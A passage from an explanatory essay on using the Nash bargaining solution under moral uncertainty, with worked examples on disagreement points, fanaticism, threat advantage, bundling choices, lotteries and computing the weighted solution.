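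A disagreement point that is very bad for everyone weakens the tendency to compromise. If failing to agree were worth −5 on both of the donor's theories, the weighted rule would give everything to X. The gains would all be large, and the logarithm is almost a straight line over a short range of large numbers, so the rule would behave much like one that adds up utilities. The economist Ken Binmore describes a similar limit for two people in *Social Contract II* (1988), where an "infinitely distant impasse" turns Nash's solution into a weighted sum, with weights that depend on how bad disagreement is for each party. In the moral case, the disagreement point would then determine how much a unit of utility on one theory counts against a unit on the other, which is the kind of intertheoretic comparison Nash's rule was supposed to avoid.

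### Candidates for moral theories

There is no fact about what moral theories would get without an agreement, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose choosing a disagreement point that makes the Nash solution give satisfactory advice about moral uncertainty. They list several candidates without settling on one.

One candidate for the disagreement point gives each theory the utility of the option it ranks lowest. This requires no information beyond the options and the theories' utilities, and it never excludes an option. It also gives the donor her 60/40 split between X and Y. The disagreement point need not be something the agent could bring about. If X and Y are the donor's only options, nothing she can do has a utility of zero on both theories.

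The drawback is that an option nobody would choose can move the disagreement point, as Abdullah's rat experiments did. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore prefer to look for the worst option only among options on the Pareto frontier.

This helps with options that are bad on every theory, but an extreme option that is good on one theory can still distort the outcome. Suppose the donor discovers a project W that is slightly better than X on T1, with a utility of 1.01, but an atrocity on T2, with a utility of −10. W is on the frontier because it is the best option on T1. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (0, −10), and the weighted rule now gives everything to X. T2 loses all of the 0.49 it had before, even though W isn't chosen.

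The random dictator point, which moved the donor's answer to (0.64, 0.44), avoids this problem if T1's favourite option stays the same, because it depends only on each theory's favourite. The agent could also carry out the lottery, and the point suits people who think that credence in a theory should give it a share of the agent's resources. But if W is available, it replaces X as T1's favourite, and the lottery includes a 60 per cent chance of an atrocity by T2's standards.

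The random dictator point also leaves less to bargain about. If X and Y are the only options, the point is already on the frontier, so no option improves on it for both theories and the donor is left with the lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also note that the point is not well defined when one theory ranks two options tied for first and another theory ranks one of them above the other.

"Doing nothing" is closer to the ordinary meaning of no agreement, since the donor's money does stay in the bank until she decides. But doing nothing is rarely neutral between moral theories. If Jane, who has some credence in anti-natalism, keeps her money instead of funding the fertility initiative, there will be no extra births, which is the best result on that view. The initiative would therefore leave anti-natalism below its disagreement utility, so the rule excludes the initiative even if Jane's credence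 in that view is only 1 per cent.

The runaway trolley has the same structure. If doing nothing is the disagreement point, it is already the best option according to a theory that forbids pushing the man, so the rule selects not pushing him. The rule would select the same option even for someone with 99 per cent credence that pushing him is right. So although many people would welcome the answer, it does not depend on the balance of moral reasons.

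Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention the option that is best on non-moral grounds. For the donor, this might be spending the money on a holiday. This is a natural description of what people do without moral guidance, but it has the same weakness, since theories on which the holiday is acceptable get a stronger bargaining position than theories on which it is wrong.

A guaranteed minimum is a compromise between these candidates. For example, we could guarantee each theory half of what it would get from the random dictator, which puts the donor's disagreement point at (0.3, 0.2). No theory can then end up with nothing, and there is still plenty to bargain over. But it is hard to justify choosing half, and the bargaining solution depends on the fraction.

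The table gives the donor's result under each of these assumptions, with her credences as exponents throughout.

| What "no agreement" means | Disagreement point | Result on T1 and T2 |
|---|---|---|
| The money does no good | (0, 0) | 0.60 and 0.49 |
| Half of the random dictator point | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.62 and 0.46 |
| Random dictator, without W | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.64 and 0.44 |
| The money goes to Y by default | (0, 1) | 0 and 1 |
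| Worst option on the frontier, once W is available | (0, −10) | 1 and 0 |
| Something much worse than any of her projects | (−5, −5) | 1 and 0 |

The first three rows all produce a lottery that is mostly Z, so a donor doesn't need to worry much about which of them to choose, but the last three give one theory everything.

### How a theory with 1 per cent credence can win

Suppose an official must sign one of two contracts to repair a dam before the flood season. Under the first, the work would finish on time. The second would also restore a wetland for insects, but 100 people would die because the work would take longer. If she signs neither, the dam will fail and 20,100 people will drown. She has 99 per cent credence in T1, a moral theory on which only people matter, and 1 per cent in T2, on which only the insects in the wetland matter.

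| Outcome | Utility on T1 | Utility on T2 |
|---|---|---|
| First contract | 1 | 0 |
| Second contract | 0 | 1 |
| No contract | −200 | 0 |

If the disagreement point is having no contract, the weighted rule selects the second contract outright, so the official lets 100 people die for the sake of a theory she almost certainly rejects.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the general condition for this. Call T1's favourite a₁ and T2's favourite a₂, and let p₁ and p₂ be the agent's credences. If these two options and the lotteries between them are the only ones available, and both theories gain something from a₂, the rule selects a₂ outright when

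p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) / (u₁(a₂) − d₁)] × [(u₂(a₂) − d₂) / (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))]

The first bracket is T1's loss from accepting a₂ divided by its remaining gain over disagreement. For the official, this is 1/200, or 0.005. The second bracket is T2's total gain from a₂ divided by its gain from choosing a₂ over a₁. It equals 1 because the insects do no better under the first contract than under no contract. The ratio of credences is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, which is more than 0.005, so the condition holds.

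The condition comes from comparing percentages. Replacing the second contract with a slightly better deal for T1 would raise T1's gain by a tiny percentage and lower T2's by a much larger one. Even after we multiply T1's percentage by 0.99 and T2's by 0.01, T2's loss is greater than T1's increase.

The official's chance of choosing the second contract grows steadily as the disagreement point gets worse for T1.

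| T1's utility if there is no agreement | Probability of the second contract |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| −9 | 10% |
| −49 | 50% |
| −99 or lower | 100% |

In the first row, each theory's disagreement utility is the utility it assigns to its worst contract, and T2's share exactly equals its credence. T2's share rises by one percentage point for each unit that disagreement gets worse for T1.

The official was always going to sign one of the two contracts, and T1 loses completely on which one. A defender of the result could say that T1 has little to complain about, since the second contract still saves 20,000 of the 20,100 people, but this compares that contract with signing neither. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt remark that it is unsurprising that a theory in a weak bargaining position does badly, but that this won't reassure anyone who finds the result fanatical. They leave open whether real cases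 meet the condition and whether fanaticism is always a mistake.

Disagreement has to be bad for one theory in particular. If having no contract were also worth −200 on T2, the second bracket would be 201 and the condition would fail by a wide margin, so the official would sign the first contract for certain.

The random dictator point can produce fanaticism too. Suppose T2's favourite option is a third plan, which T1 rates at −20,000, and T2 rates the second contract nearly as highly as this plan, at 0.9. A random dictator would carry out the plan with a probability of 1 per cent. That lowers T1's disagreement utility to about −199, and the rule again selects the second contract. The worse a theory's favourite option is according to other theories, the more they give up to avoid a small chance of it.

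A high disagreement point can also produce fanaticism in a simpler way. If T2 would get 0.9 without an agreement, every lottery with less than a 90 per cent chance of the second contract leaves T2 below its disagreement point. The rule excludes these lotteries before comparing products, so the official's low credence in T2 makes no difference.

### Impasse and exit

When the bargainers are people, there is usually a fact about what would happen without a deal, but there may be more than one. Binmore distinguishes the impasse point, which is what the parties get while they are still arguing, from the exit point, which is what they get after one of them leaves for good. In a wage dispute, the impasse point is what the parties get during a strike, and the worker's exit point is their next-best job.

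Suppose a worker and an employer can create £100 a day together, and both value money in proportion to its amount. During a strike, neither gets anything. The employer has no alternative to this worker, but the worker could take another job.

| Pay in the other job | Worker's pay if exit is the disagreement point | Worker's pay if impasse is the disagreement point |
|---|---|---|
| £30 | £65 | £50 |
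| £60 | £80 | £60 |

Labour economists have traditionally used the exit point. Binmore argues that this is usually wrong unless the parties can commit themselves to leaving. When he and his colleagues added the possibility of exit to Rubinstein's game of alternating offers, the disagreement point stayed at the impasse, and the outside job only ruled out deals that paid less than that job. A worker who could earn £30 elsewhere cannot credibly threaten to leave a job that pays £50. The exit point does become the disagreement point if the main pressure to agree is the risk that talks will collapse for reasons beyond the parties' control.

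In Binmore's model, the exit point sets the minimum each party must receive, and a separate impasse point sets the zero for measuring gains. We could split these roles for moral theories too. If the donor treats the random dictator point of (0.6, 0.4) only as a minimum and still measures gains from (0, 0), her answer stays at (0.60, 0.49), which already meets the minimum.

Binmore also warns against starting from an imaginary collapse of society when the parties already have a working arrangement. Suppose managers and workers are discussing how to reform an inefficient firm that will carry on as before if the talks fail. The disagreement point is then the firm's present performance, not its closure, which would be worse for everyone but which nobody is proposing.

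The reform will probably happen in stages, and each stage changes what the parties would have if the talks broke down at that point. As long as the disagreement point moves in a straight line towards the agreed outcome, the remaining gains stay in the same ratio, so Nash's rule still selects the same outcome and neither side has a reason to reopen the deal. If one side made all its concessions first, the other could ask for new terms halfway through.

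With three or more parties, "no agreement" is ambiguous in another way, because some of them may agree without the others. Treutlein gives an example in which three parties get utilities of (5, 5, 15) if each acts alone. A deal among all three could give them (6, 6, 17). But the first two can get 8 each by cooperating with each other, which leaves the third with 5. No feasible deal gives the first two 8 each and the third 15, so any deal that protects the third's 15 gives one of the others a reason to leave.

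Treutlein concludes that what each party gets by acting alone may be the wrong disagreement point. He suggests instead using the most a party could secure if the others made whatever efficient deals were worst for it, without anyone acting purely to cause harm. The third party's disagreement utility would then be 5 instead of 15. The disagreement point is also ambiguous in practical cases, such as a bargain over what an AI system should do, where "no agreement" could mean that nobody builds the system or that one party builds it alone.

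### Nash's threats

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) let the parties choose the disagreement point themselves. Each party first announces a threat, which is an action it must carry out if there is no deal. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the Nash bargaining solution then determines the deal. Because both parties can foresee how their threats will affect the deal, each picks the threat that will get it the best terms.

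In Treutlein's two-player example, the first player chooses between two actions and the second chooses among three. The table lists the first player's utility, then the second's.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player looks after itself | Second player does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| First player looks after itself | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

If each player acts alone, both look after themselves and get 3. With (3, 3) as the disagreement point, Nash's rule has both cooperate, and they get 4 each. But suppose the second player threatens an action that would cost the second player 1 unit and the first player 6. The threat moves the disagreement point to (−3, 2), and the rule now gives the second player 4.75 and the first player 2.5, which is less than the 3 the first player would have had without negotiating.

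Neither player can improve on these threats. If the first player threatened to cooperate, its disagreement utility would fall to −4 and its share of the deal to 2. If the second player threatened to look after itself, it would get only 4. In Nash's two-player game, there is always exactly one disagreement point from which neither player can gain by changing its threat. Treutlein thinks there might be several such points when there are more than two parties.

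Nash also supported this version with axioms, adapting the earlier ones and adding two. Under the first new axiom, taking strategies away from a party cannot improve that party's result. Under the second, there is always a way to restrict both parties to a single threat each without improving a given party's result. A general who burns his bridges can gain from having fewer options, but only because he had no other way to commit himself to fighting. His case does not count against the first axiom, because Nash's parties can already bind themselves to any threat they like.

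That assumption is also the model's weak point. Carrying out the threat would leave the second player with 2 instead of 3, so it would rather not do so if the talks failed. Binmore observes that "to announce a commitment is not to make a commitment". Some mechanism has to enforce the commitment. A theory that assumes such a mechanism without explaining where it comes from builds in an advantage for whoever makes the worst threat.

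### Threat advantage and fairness

John Rawls thought that the advantage a party gains from threats ruled out bargaining theory as an account of justice. In *A Theory of Justice*, he criticized Braithwaite's arbitration between the trumpeter and the pianist. The trumpeter would rather they both play at once than have silence, while the pianist prefers silence to a din. The trumpeter can therefore threaten to play all the time with little loss to himself, and Braithwaite's solution gives him more of the evenings. Rawls objected that dividing goods according to threat advantage is not a principle of justice, and that the arbitration lacked a morally acceptable starting point.

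Braithwaite's rule differs from Nash's, but the objection applies to both. Nash's rule favors anyone who can make disagreement harm others much more than themselves. The objection applies even when nobody makes a threat. In the dam example, the insect theory has no intentions, and it wins because the failure of the dam would be no loss by its standards.

David Gauthier, who built a theory of morality on rational bargaining, argued that threats should not affect the disagreement point. In a passage that Binmore quotes from *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier says that rational people always reach a deal, so they never carry out their threats. He calls these threats "idle" because people can't credibly threaten to do what they wouldn't choose to do. Gauthier starts the bargain from what people would have if they had not preyed on one another, so that nobody profits from past coercion.

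Binmore answers that an action can affect a bargain without taking place. Drivers stop at red lights because of what would happen if they didn't. Similarly, what people agree to depends on what they expect to follow a refusal, even if nobody ever refuses. If reasoning about such hypothetical events were a mistake, game theorists would have to give up subgame perfection and much else. Binmore agrees with Gauthier that Nash's threat game is the wrong tool for a social contract, but his reason is that the people making the contract cannot bind themselves to their threats.

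The two also disagree about where the starting point comes from. Gauthier selects it by moral criteria. Binmore finds these criteria ad hoc and is uneasy about selecting a starting point at all, since he thinks the circumstances of the bargain should make it inevitable. He can take this position because he uses Nash's rule only to predict what self-interested people would do, and he says that it "has no merit as an ethical concept". If the rule only predicts, disliking its result is no objection to it. But that defense isn't available to someone who uses the rule to decide what she ought to do or to arbitrate fairly between others.

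Treutlein raises the possibility that rational agents would instead refuse to give in to coercion. If the first player in his example is known to ignore threats, the second gains nothing by making one. The first player could then treat (3, 3) as the disagreement point whatever the second player says. But an agent can follow this policy only if it can tell a threat from an ordinary offer. A shopkeeper who says "pay me or you won't get the bread" is not extorting the customer, because the customer had no claim to the bread. As Treutlein notes, the difference between extortion and fair trade depends on what we take as the default.

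### A morally chosen baseline

The remaining option is to choose the disagreement point on moral grounds. Studtmann (2025) does this in *Justice as Optimific Bargaining*, in answer to Rawls. He argues that rational agents who follow a moral rule combining Kantian and utilitarian ideas would select the highest possible disagreement points and treat them as rights. This is meant to give the parties equal bargaining power, in line with Rawls's principle of equal basic liberties.

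A moral baseline can correct some of the rule's worst results. When a rich person and a poor person with only £1 divided £100, Nash's rule gave the poor person about £23. If each instead has a right to £40 whatever happens, they bargain only over the last £20. The poor person then gets about £49.50 in total, because someone who is sure of £40 has much less reason to accept bad terms for the rest. If the £40 were only a minimum, and we still measured gains from receiving none of the £100, the poor person would get exactly £40.

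A baseline of £40 each needs a justification, and people who disagree about how to divide money tend to disagree about rights to it. A libertarian might say that the rich person is entitled to whatever they could have got alone, while a socialist might say that the poor person should start with more. If both parties value money in proportion to its amount and have equal weights, each extra pound in one party's baseline adds 50p to that party's final share. For any option on the Pareto frontier, there is a disagreement point that makes Nash's rule select it, so an argument about the baseline can be an argument about the whole outcome.

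Bargaining over the disagreement point doesn't solve the problem of choosing one. Applying Nash's rule to that dispute would require another disagreement point, specifying what happens if the parties can't agree on the first, and so on without end. At some stage, somebody has to set a disagreement point by other means.

This may be less of a problem for people than it sounds. People who can't agree on how to share wealth may still agree that nobody should profit from threats of violence, and that agreement is enough to reject (−3, 2) as the disagreement point in Treutlein's example. They may also more readily accept a general policy for setting disagreement points before they know which disputes it will apply to.

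Moral theories provide less basis for choosing a disagreement point, because they often disagree about the facts that would define one, such as whether letting someone die is as bad as killing them. Deciding what each theory is entitled to requires a moral view, and the agent turned to bargaining because she was unsure which moral view to hold. She can avoid this problem by using a formula that depends only on utilities and credences, like the random dictator point or the worst option on the frontier, but she still has to choose between the formulas. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would have her check which one gives acceptable verdicts, but someone who already thinks the official should sign the first contract will reject any baseline that leads to signing the second.

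## Drawing up the options and computing the result

Before applying Nash's rule, we have to decide how many choices to settle in a single bargain and which options to list for each. Either decision can change the result.

### One bargain or several

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support local homeless people. She gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory and a commonsense theory. On the utilitarian theory, killing one person is slightly better than letting two die, but it matters much more that the money goes to reducing extinction risk. On the commonsense theory, supporting the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk, but it matters much more that Jenny doesn't kill anyone.

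| Jenny's combined choice | Utility on the utilitarian theory | Utility on the commonsense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction-risk work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction-risk work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny settles the choices separately, with each theory's worst result as the disagreement point, both problems have the same form as the donor's choice between projects X and Y. Under the rule, she should toss a fair coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, so the expected utility is 0 on both theories. She has a one in four chance of killing someone and supporting the homeless, a combination that is terrible on both theories.

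If she settles them together, the disagreement point is (−10, −10), and the rule selects letting two die and funding extinction-risk work. As in the earlier example of dinner and charity, this combination follows each theory on the choice that matters more under that theory. It scores 9 under both theories, a gain of 19 for each, so the product of the gains is 361, compared with 100 for the two coin tosses. The rule would select this combination for any credence in the utilitarian theory between 5 and 95 per cent.

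This worries Greaves and Cotton-Barratt because nobody can consider every choice in their life at once. A usable rule should therefore give roughly the same advice about part of a life whether it is applied to that part alone or to the whole life. A life can also be divided in many ways, none more correct than the rest, so the advice should be similar for most of them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this requirement small-world consistency, and Jenny's case shows that Nash's rule violates it.

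Maximising expected choiceworthiness meets the requirement as long as each theory's recommendation for one choice doesn't depend on the other choice. If the numbers in Jenny's table were in a common unit, letting two die would beat killing one by 19 to 1, and extinction-risk work would beat supporting the homeless by the same margin. She would get the same answer whether she evaluated the two choices together or separately.

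That advantage depends on having a common unit. Some versions of expected choiceworthiness create one by giving every theory the same spread of utilities over the available options, but Kaczmarek and colleagues note that one such version also has the small-worlds problem. If we give both of Jenny's theories the same spread on each choice, each choice is a tie when she makes it separately, but when she makes them together, letting two die and funding extinction-risk work wins. Measuring the spread over all possible options would avoid this, but someone would have to specify what those options are.

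Kaczmarek and colleagues also suggest how to decide which choices belong together. On their view, decisionism, a person's options are the plans she is able to decide on now. Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the donation at the same time, so she should bundle them. She can't decide now on a plan for the rest of her life, so she doesn't have to consider one. This gives the right answer in Jenny's case, but it makes the moral advice depend on how far ahead a person can plan. Kaczmarek and colleagues also leave open exactly what being able to decide on a plan requires.

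Bundled choices may also come at different times. Suppose Jenny lets the two people die today and will make the donation next week. If she treats the donation as a new problem, she will toss a coin to decide it, and the utilitarian theory's expected utility will fall from 9 to −0.5. This would undo the deal, in which that theory conceded on killing in exchange for the donation. Jenny can prevent this by keeping the original disagreement point of (−10, −10). Her two remaining options have gains of (19, 19) and (0, 20), and the rule still selects extinction-risk work. Independence of irrelevant alternatives guarantees this, because her original solution is still available.

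Plant thinks the bundling problem shows only that decisions are complicated in practice, as they are even for people with no moral doubts. In his example, a student has 40 per cent credence in a theory that prioritises existential risk and 60 per cent in one that prioritises poverty. She has to choose between careers in AI safety research and international development, and decide where to donate. If she considers the choices separately, she may try to divide her career 60/40, and she is unlikely to succeed in either field. If she considers them together, she can specialise in one field and give more money to the other. For instance, if her career makes up 60 per cent of what she can contribute and her donations the other 40 per cent, the weighted rule could assign her career to development and all her donations to AI safety.

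Plant's reply doesn't fully answer the objection that solving part of the problem may tell us little about the solution to the whole. But we still have a good reason to bundle choices when we can. Suppose two theories disagree about a series of choices, each with two options, and the disagreement point is each theory's worst result. If we settle each choice by a separate lottery, each theory gets a fraction of its best possible total gain equal to our credence in it. The bundled solution guarantees each theory at least that fraction, so neither can lose from bundling. If the theories agree about the choices' relative importance, bundling changes nothing. Jenny therefore only needs to look for choices whose relative importance the theories dispute.

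The problem also arises when people bargain. *Bargaining and the Theory of Cooperative Games*, an anthology in the tradition Nash started, includes papers from the 1980s and 1990s on whether to negotiate several issues at once.

### Which options to list

The most valuable options to look for are those that every theory considers fairly good. In another version of Jane's case, from Kaczmarek and colleagues, she has equal credence in total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, and can fund fertility treatment, contraception or malaria nets. Splitting the money between fertility treatment and contraception achieves nothing on either theory, because the extra births and the prevented births cancel out.

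Suppose that giving all the money to fertility treatment is worth 10 on utilitarianism and −10 on anti-natalism, that contraception has the opposite values, and that nets are worth 3 on both theories. If f, c and m are the fractions of the money that go to fertility treatment, contraception and nets, and the disagreement point is an even division between the first two charities, the Nash product is

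(10f − 10c + 3m) × (−10f + 10c + 3m) = 9m² − 100(f − c)²

The Nash product is largest when all the money goes to nets, which gives each theory a gain of 3. If Jane had left nets off her list, no option would have given both theories a gain.

Suppose each theory's favourite option is worth 1 on that theory and 0 on the other, disagreement is worth 0 on both, and a compromise is worth z on both. The weighted rule then selects the compromise with certainty if neither theory has a credence above z. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, z is 0.7, so the rule selects the compromise whenever the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. The first donor's joint project Z is worth only 0.55, which is less than her credence of 0.6 in T1, so the rule adds a small chance of X.

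Including an option that is bad on every theory should not change the result, but it can if the option affects the disagreement point. For example, including the rat experiments switched Abdullah's grant from the disease project to the cash transfers.

Expected choiceworthiness can go wrong in the same way if we scale each theory's values from 0 to 1 over the available options. With equal credences and no rat experiments, the disease project scores 0.7 and the cash transfers 0.5. Adding the rat experiments stretches one theory's range from 10 points to 70, and the cash transfers then win by 0.93 to 0.91. Under either rule, Abdullah can solve the problem by setting the disagreement point or the range using only options on the Pareto frontier. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore consider the two approaches about equally good in this respect.

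To find the frontier, we have to compare each option with lotteries as well as with the other options. Suppose the first donor could also fund a project worth 0.75 on T1 and 0.2 on T2. None of X, Y and Z is better on both theories. But a lottery with a 4/9 chance of X and a 5/9 chance of Z is worth 0.75 on T1 and about 0.31 on T2, so she can rule out the new project.

### Lotteries and divided budgets

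Nash included lotteries among the options from the start. He used "anticipation" for anything a person might expect, including a coin toss that will decide whether they get a Buick or a Cadillac tomorrow. Lotteries make the feasible set convex, which the uniqueness proof requires. They also allow a compromise between two moral theories when an agent can't carry out part of each theory's favourite option.

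The drawback is that the rule can rate a lottery as highly as a compromise without risk, as it did with the donor's 60/40 coin toss and the 60/40 division of her budget. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain this by separating two kinds of uncertainty. The rule first averages over chance events within each theory, then multiplies the theories' average gains. It therefore favours even gains across theories, but not across the possible outcomes of a gamble.

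They illustrate this with two acts, a and b, whose results depend on which of two equally likely states of the world is actual. The agent has equal credence in the two theories. This table adds a third act to their example.

| Act | Utilities on T1 and T2 in state 1 | Utilities on T1 and T2 in state 2 | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| b | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
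| c | 3 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 1.5 and 1.5 |

If the utilities are in a common unit, all three acts have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5. With disagreement at (0, 0) and exponents of 0.5, the Nash product is 1.5 for a and about 1.41 for b, so the rule prefers a. (The 2019 draft gives about 0.58 and 0.5, but these are the base-2 logarithms of the products.) Act c also has a product of 1.5, although it will turn out either very well or very badly on both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think a rule that avoids moral risk shouldn't rank an act like c equal to one that is safe on every theory.

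A defender could reply that each theory's utilities already include its attitude to risk, so both theories consider a and c equally good. Expected choiceworthiness also scores the divided budget and the weighted coin equally, at 0.52 on the donor's figures, but maximizing it recommends neither because giving everything to X scores 0.6. The objection to Nash's rule is therefore that its only reason for dividing the budget supports the coin equally well.

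The tie disappears if either theory is averse to risk. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor with 60/40 credences. On both of the donor's theories, a sure donation is at least as good as a gamble with the same expected amount. Suppose the good done on each theory is the square root of its charity's share of the budget. A 60/40 division is then worth 0.77 on T1 and 0.63 on T2, while the coin is still worth only 0.6 and 0.4. Nash's rule now ranks dividing the money strictly above the coin, and the best division is still 60/40. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness would also divide the money, but at about 69/31.

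Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider another defence of the coin. If 10,000 donors each tossed a 60/40 coin, about 6,000 of them would fund X, and the result would be almost the same as if every donor had divided her budget. They reply that this uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem between donors, when we should first work out what one uncertain person ought to do. The defence also fails if one foundation provides all the money.

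Dividing a resource isn't always a compromise, however. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flood in which 10 giraffes are trapped in one mine shaft and 20 canaries in another. You have equal credence in Peter Singer's view that all these animals count equally and in a view, based on Shelly Kagan's, that a canary counts for a quarter as much as a giraffe. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and none in the other. If you divide your bricks between the shafts, all the animals die. If you block neither, some of each survive, which is worth 16 on Singer's view and 8 on Kagan's. If the disagreement point is a fair coin toss between blocking one shaft and the other, it is worth 15 and 7.5, so the rule selects blocking neither.

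Randomising also conflicts with the principle in standard decision theory that a lottery between two equally good options is just as good as either of them. Under Nash's rule, X and Y both have a product of zero, but a fair coin toss between them has a product of 0.5. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count this as an objection in itself, since any real alternative to expected choiceworthiness must violate some axiom of expected utility theory. But it is awkward in practice, because if the coin selects X and the donor repeats the calculation before paying, the result will be to toss again. She therefore has to treat the first toss as binding.

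Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about randomising. One of them finds it plausible in cases like the runaway trolley, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They suggest that anyone who dislikes randomising calculate the lottery and then choose its most probable option. The first donor would then fund Z, and the bystander with 90 per cent credence that pushing the man is wrong wouldn't push him. If only X and Y were available, the donor would give everything to X, as "my favourite theory" recommends. But if two halves of T1 favoured different charities, with probabilities of 30 per cent each, the donor would choose Y, because its 40 per cent would be the highest probability.

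### Solving the donor's problem

It is easier to maximise the weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains, which selects the same option as the Nash product:

w₁ log(u₁(x) − d₁) + w₂ log(u₂(x) − d₂)

When lotteries are available, the unknowns are the probabilities of the options. Each party's expected gain is the average of its gains from the options, weighted by those probabilities, and the logarithm is concave, meaning that its slope falls as the gain rises. Therefore, if no small change in the probabilities can increase the weighted sum of the logarithms, no large change can either. Standard software can solve such problems even with many parties and options.

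With two parties, we can find the answer by hand. The first donor has weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and a disagreement point of (0, 0). Her frontier has two straight edges, from X to Z and from Z to Y.

On the edge from X to Z, let q be the probability of X. The gain on T1 is q + 0.55(1 − q), or 0.55 + 0.45q, and the gain on T2 is 0.55(1 − q). Raising q increases the first gain and reduces the second. At the peak, the two effects on the weighted sum of logarithms are equal:

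0.6 × 0.45 / (0.55 + 0.45q) = 0.4 / (1 − q)

Multiplying out gives 0.27 − 0.27q = 0.22 + 0.18q, so q is 0.05/0.45, or 1/9. The donor should choose X with probability 1/9 and Z with probability 8/9. Her expected utilities are 0.60 on T1 and about 0.49 on T2.

We also have to check the edge from Z to Y. Starting from Z, a small probability r of Y changes the sum of logarithms by about (0.4 × 0.45/0.55 − 0.6) × r, or −0.27r. Adding any chance of Y therefore makes the result worse.

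| Plan | Utility on T1 | Utility on T2 | Weighted Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of X, 40% chance of Y | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.510 |
| Z for certain | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.550 |
| 1/9 chance of X, 8/9 chance of Z | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.553 |
| 1/3 chance of X, 2/3 chance of Z | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.540 |

The best lottery scores only slightly higher than funding Z with certainty, so a donor who prefers not to gamble loses very little by choosing Z.

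A theorem in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's paper gives a shortcut that doesn't need calculus. We extend the line through X and Z to the points where one theory gains nothing, (1, 0) and (0, 1.22). The best point on this longer line gives each theory a fraction of its maximum equal to its weight, so T1 gets 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and T2 gets 0.4 × 1.22, or about 0.49. This point is between X and Z, so it is the best lottery between them. If it had fallen outside that segment, the nearer of X and Z would have been the best choice. With more than two options on the frontier, we can repeat this for each edge and compare the products.

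If the weights add up to 1, a quick test also works for any proposed answer and any number of parties. Each party's gain from an option is divided by its gain from the proposed answer and multiplied by its weight, and the option's total is the sum of these results. The proposed answer is correct if no option's total exceeds 1. For the donor, the totals are 1 for X, 1 for Z and 0.82 for Y.

The solution is a unique pair of utilities, but more than one option may produce it. If another project had the same utilities as Z on both theories, for example, the donor could substitute it for Z in the lottery. She can break such ties on other grounds, such as a preference for dividing her money over tossing a coin.

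### When the options are indivisible

If lotteries aren't available and the options are indivisible, we can only calculate the product for each option and choose the option with the largest product. The donor would fund Z. If X and Y were her only options, both products would be zero and the rule would give her no guidance. The same happens whenever two theories have opposite favourites, there is no option in between, and the disagreement point is the worst result for each theory. Options with positive products can also tie, and then we need a separate tie-breaker. *Bargaining and the Theory of Cooperative Games* reprints papers by John Conley and Simon Wilkie (1991) and by Lin Zhou (1997) on bargaining problems without convexity.

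The calculation can also become much harder, because the number of options grows quickly. Bill and Jack's nine items can be divided in 512 ways, which a computer can check instantly. With 50 items there would be more than a quadrillion ways.

Gradual improvement doesn't always find the best division either. Suppose two sisters inherit five items that they both value at 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. The best division gives one sister both 3s and the other all the 2s, for a product of 6 × 6 = 36. If the search starts with 3 and 2 for one sister and 3, 2 and 2 for the other, the product is 5 × 7 = 35. No single transfer increases it, so a search that moves one item at a time would stop there.

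When both parties agree on what each item is worth, maximising the product means making the two totals as nearly equal as possible. Computer scientists call this the partition problem, and no known method solves it quickly for every long list of values. If the sisters were willing to toss coins for individual items, the calculation would be easy again, since they would only need to find one probability for each item.

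### Checking the answer

Four quick tests can catch mistakes and show how much the result depends on the set-up. The figures are for the first donor.

- Multiply every utility on one theory by 10, including its disagreement utility. The probabilities should stay at 1/9 for X and 8/9 for Z. If they change, there is a mistake in the calculation.
- Replace T1 with two identical theories that have credences of 0.3 each. The result should again stay the same. If it moves towards X, the exponents are probably wrong, for example because each theory has an equal weight.
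- Try another plausible disagreement point. Moving it from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.2) changes the result only from (0.60, 0.49) to (0.62, 0.46). A large change would mean that the donor needs a good argument for her choice of disagreement point before she relies on the answer.
- Add an option that is bad on every theory, such as a project worth 0.2 on T1 and −3 on T2. Nothing should change. But if the disagreement point is the worst result among all the options, it moves to (0, −3) and the rule gives everything to X. The donor should then leave dominated options out when she sets the disagreement point.

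## Comparing the result with what other rules select

The first donor, with credences of 0.6 in T1 and 0.4 in T2, ended up with a 1/9 chance of project X and an 8/9 chance of the joint project Z. Other rules give different results for the same utilities. The last column of this table shows what each rule selects if we multiply every utility on T2 by 100, which doesn't change how T2 ranks options or lotteries.

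| Rule | Selection | Utilities on T1 and T2 | Selection with T2 multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| My favourite theory | X | 1 and 0 | X |
| Expected choiceworthiness, figures as given | X | 1 and 0 | Y |
| Expected choiceworthiness, each theory rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | X | 1 and 0 | X |
| Equal gains | Z | 0.55 and 0.55 | 98% chance of X, 2% chance of Z |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, unweighted | Z | 0.55 and 0.55 | Z |
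| Weighted Nash | 1/9 chance of X, 8/9 chance of Z | 0.60 and 0.49 | No change |
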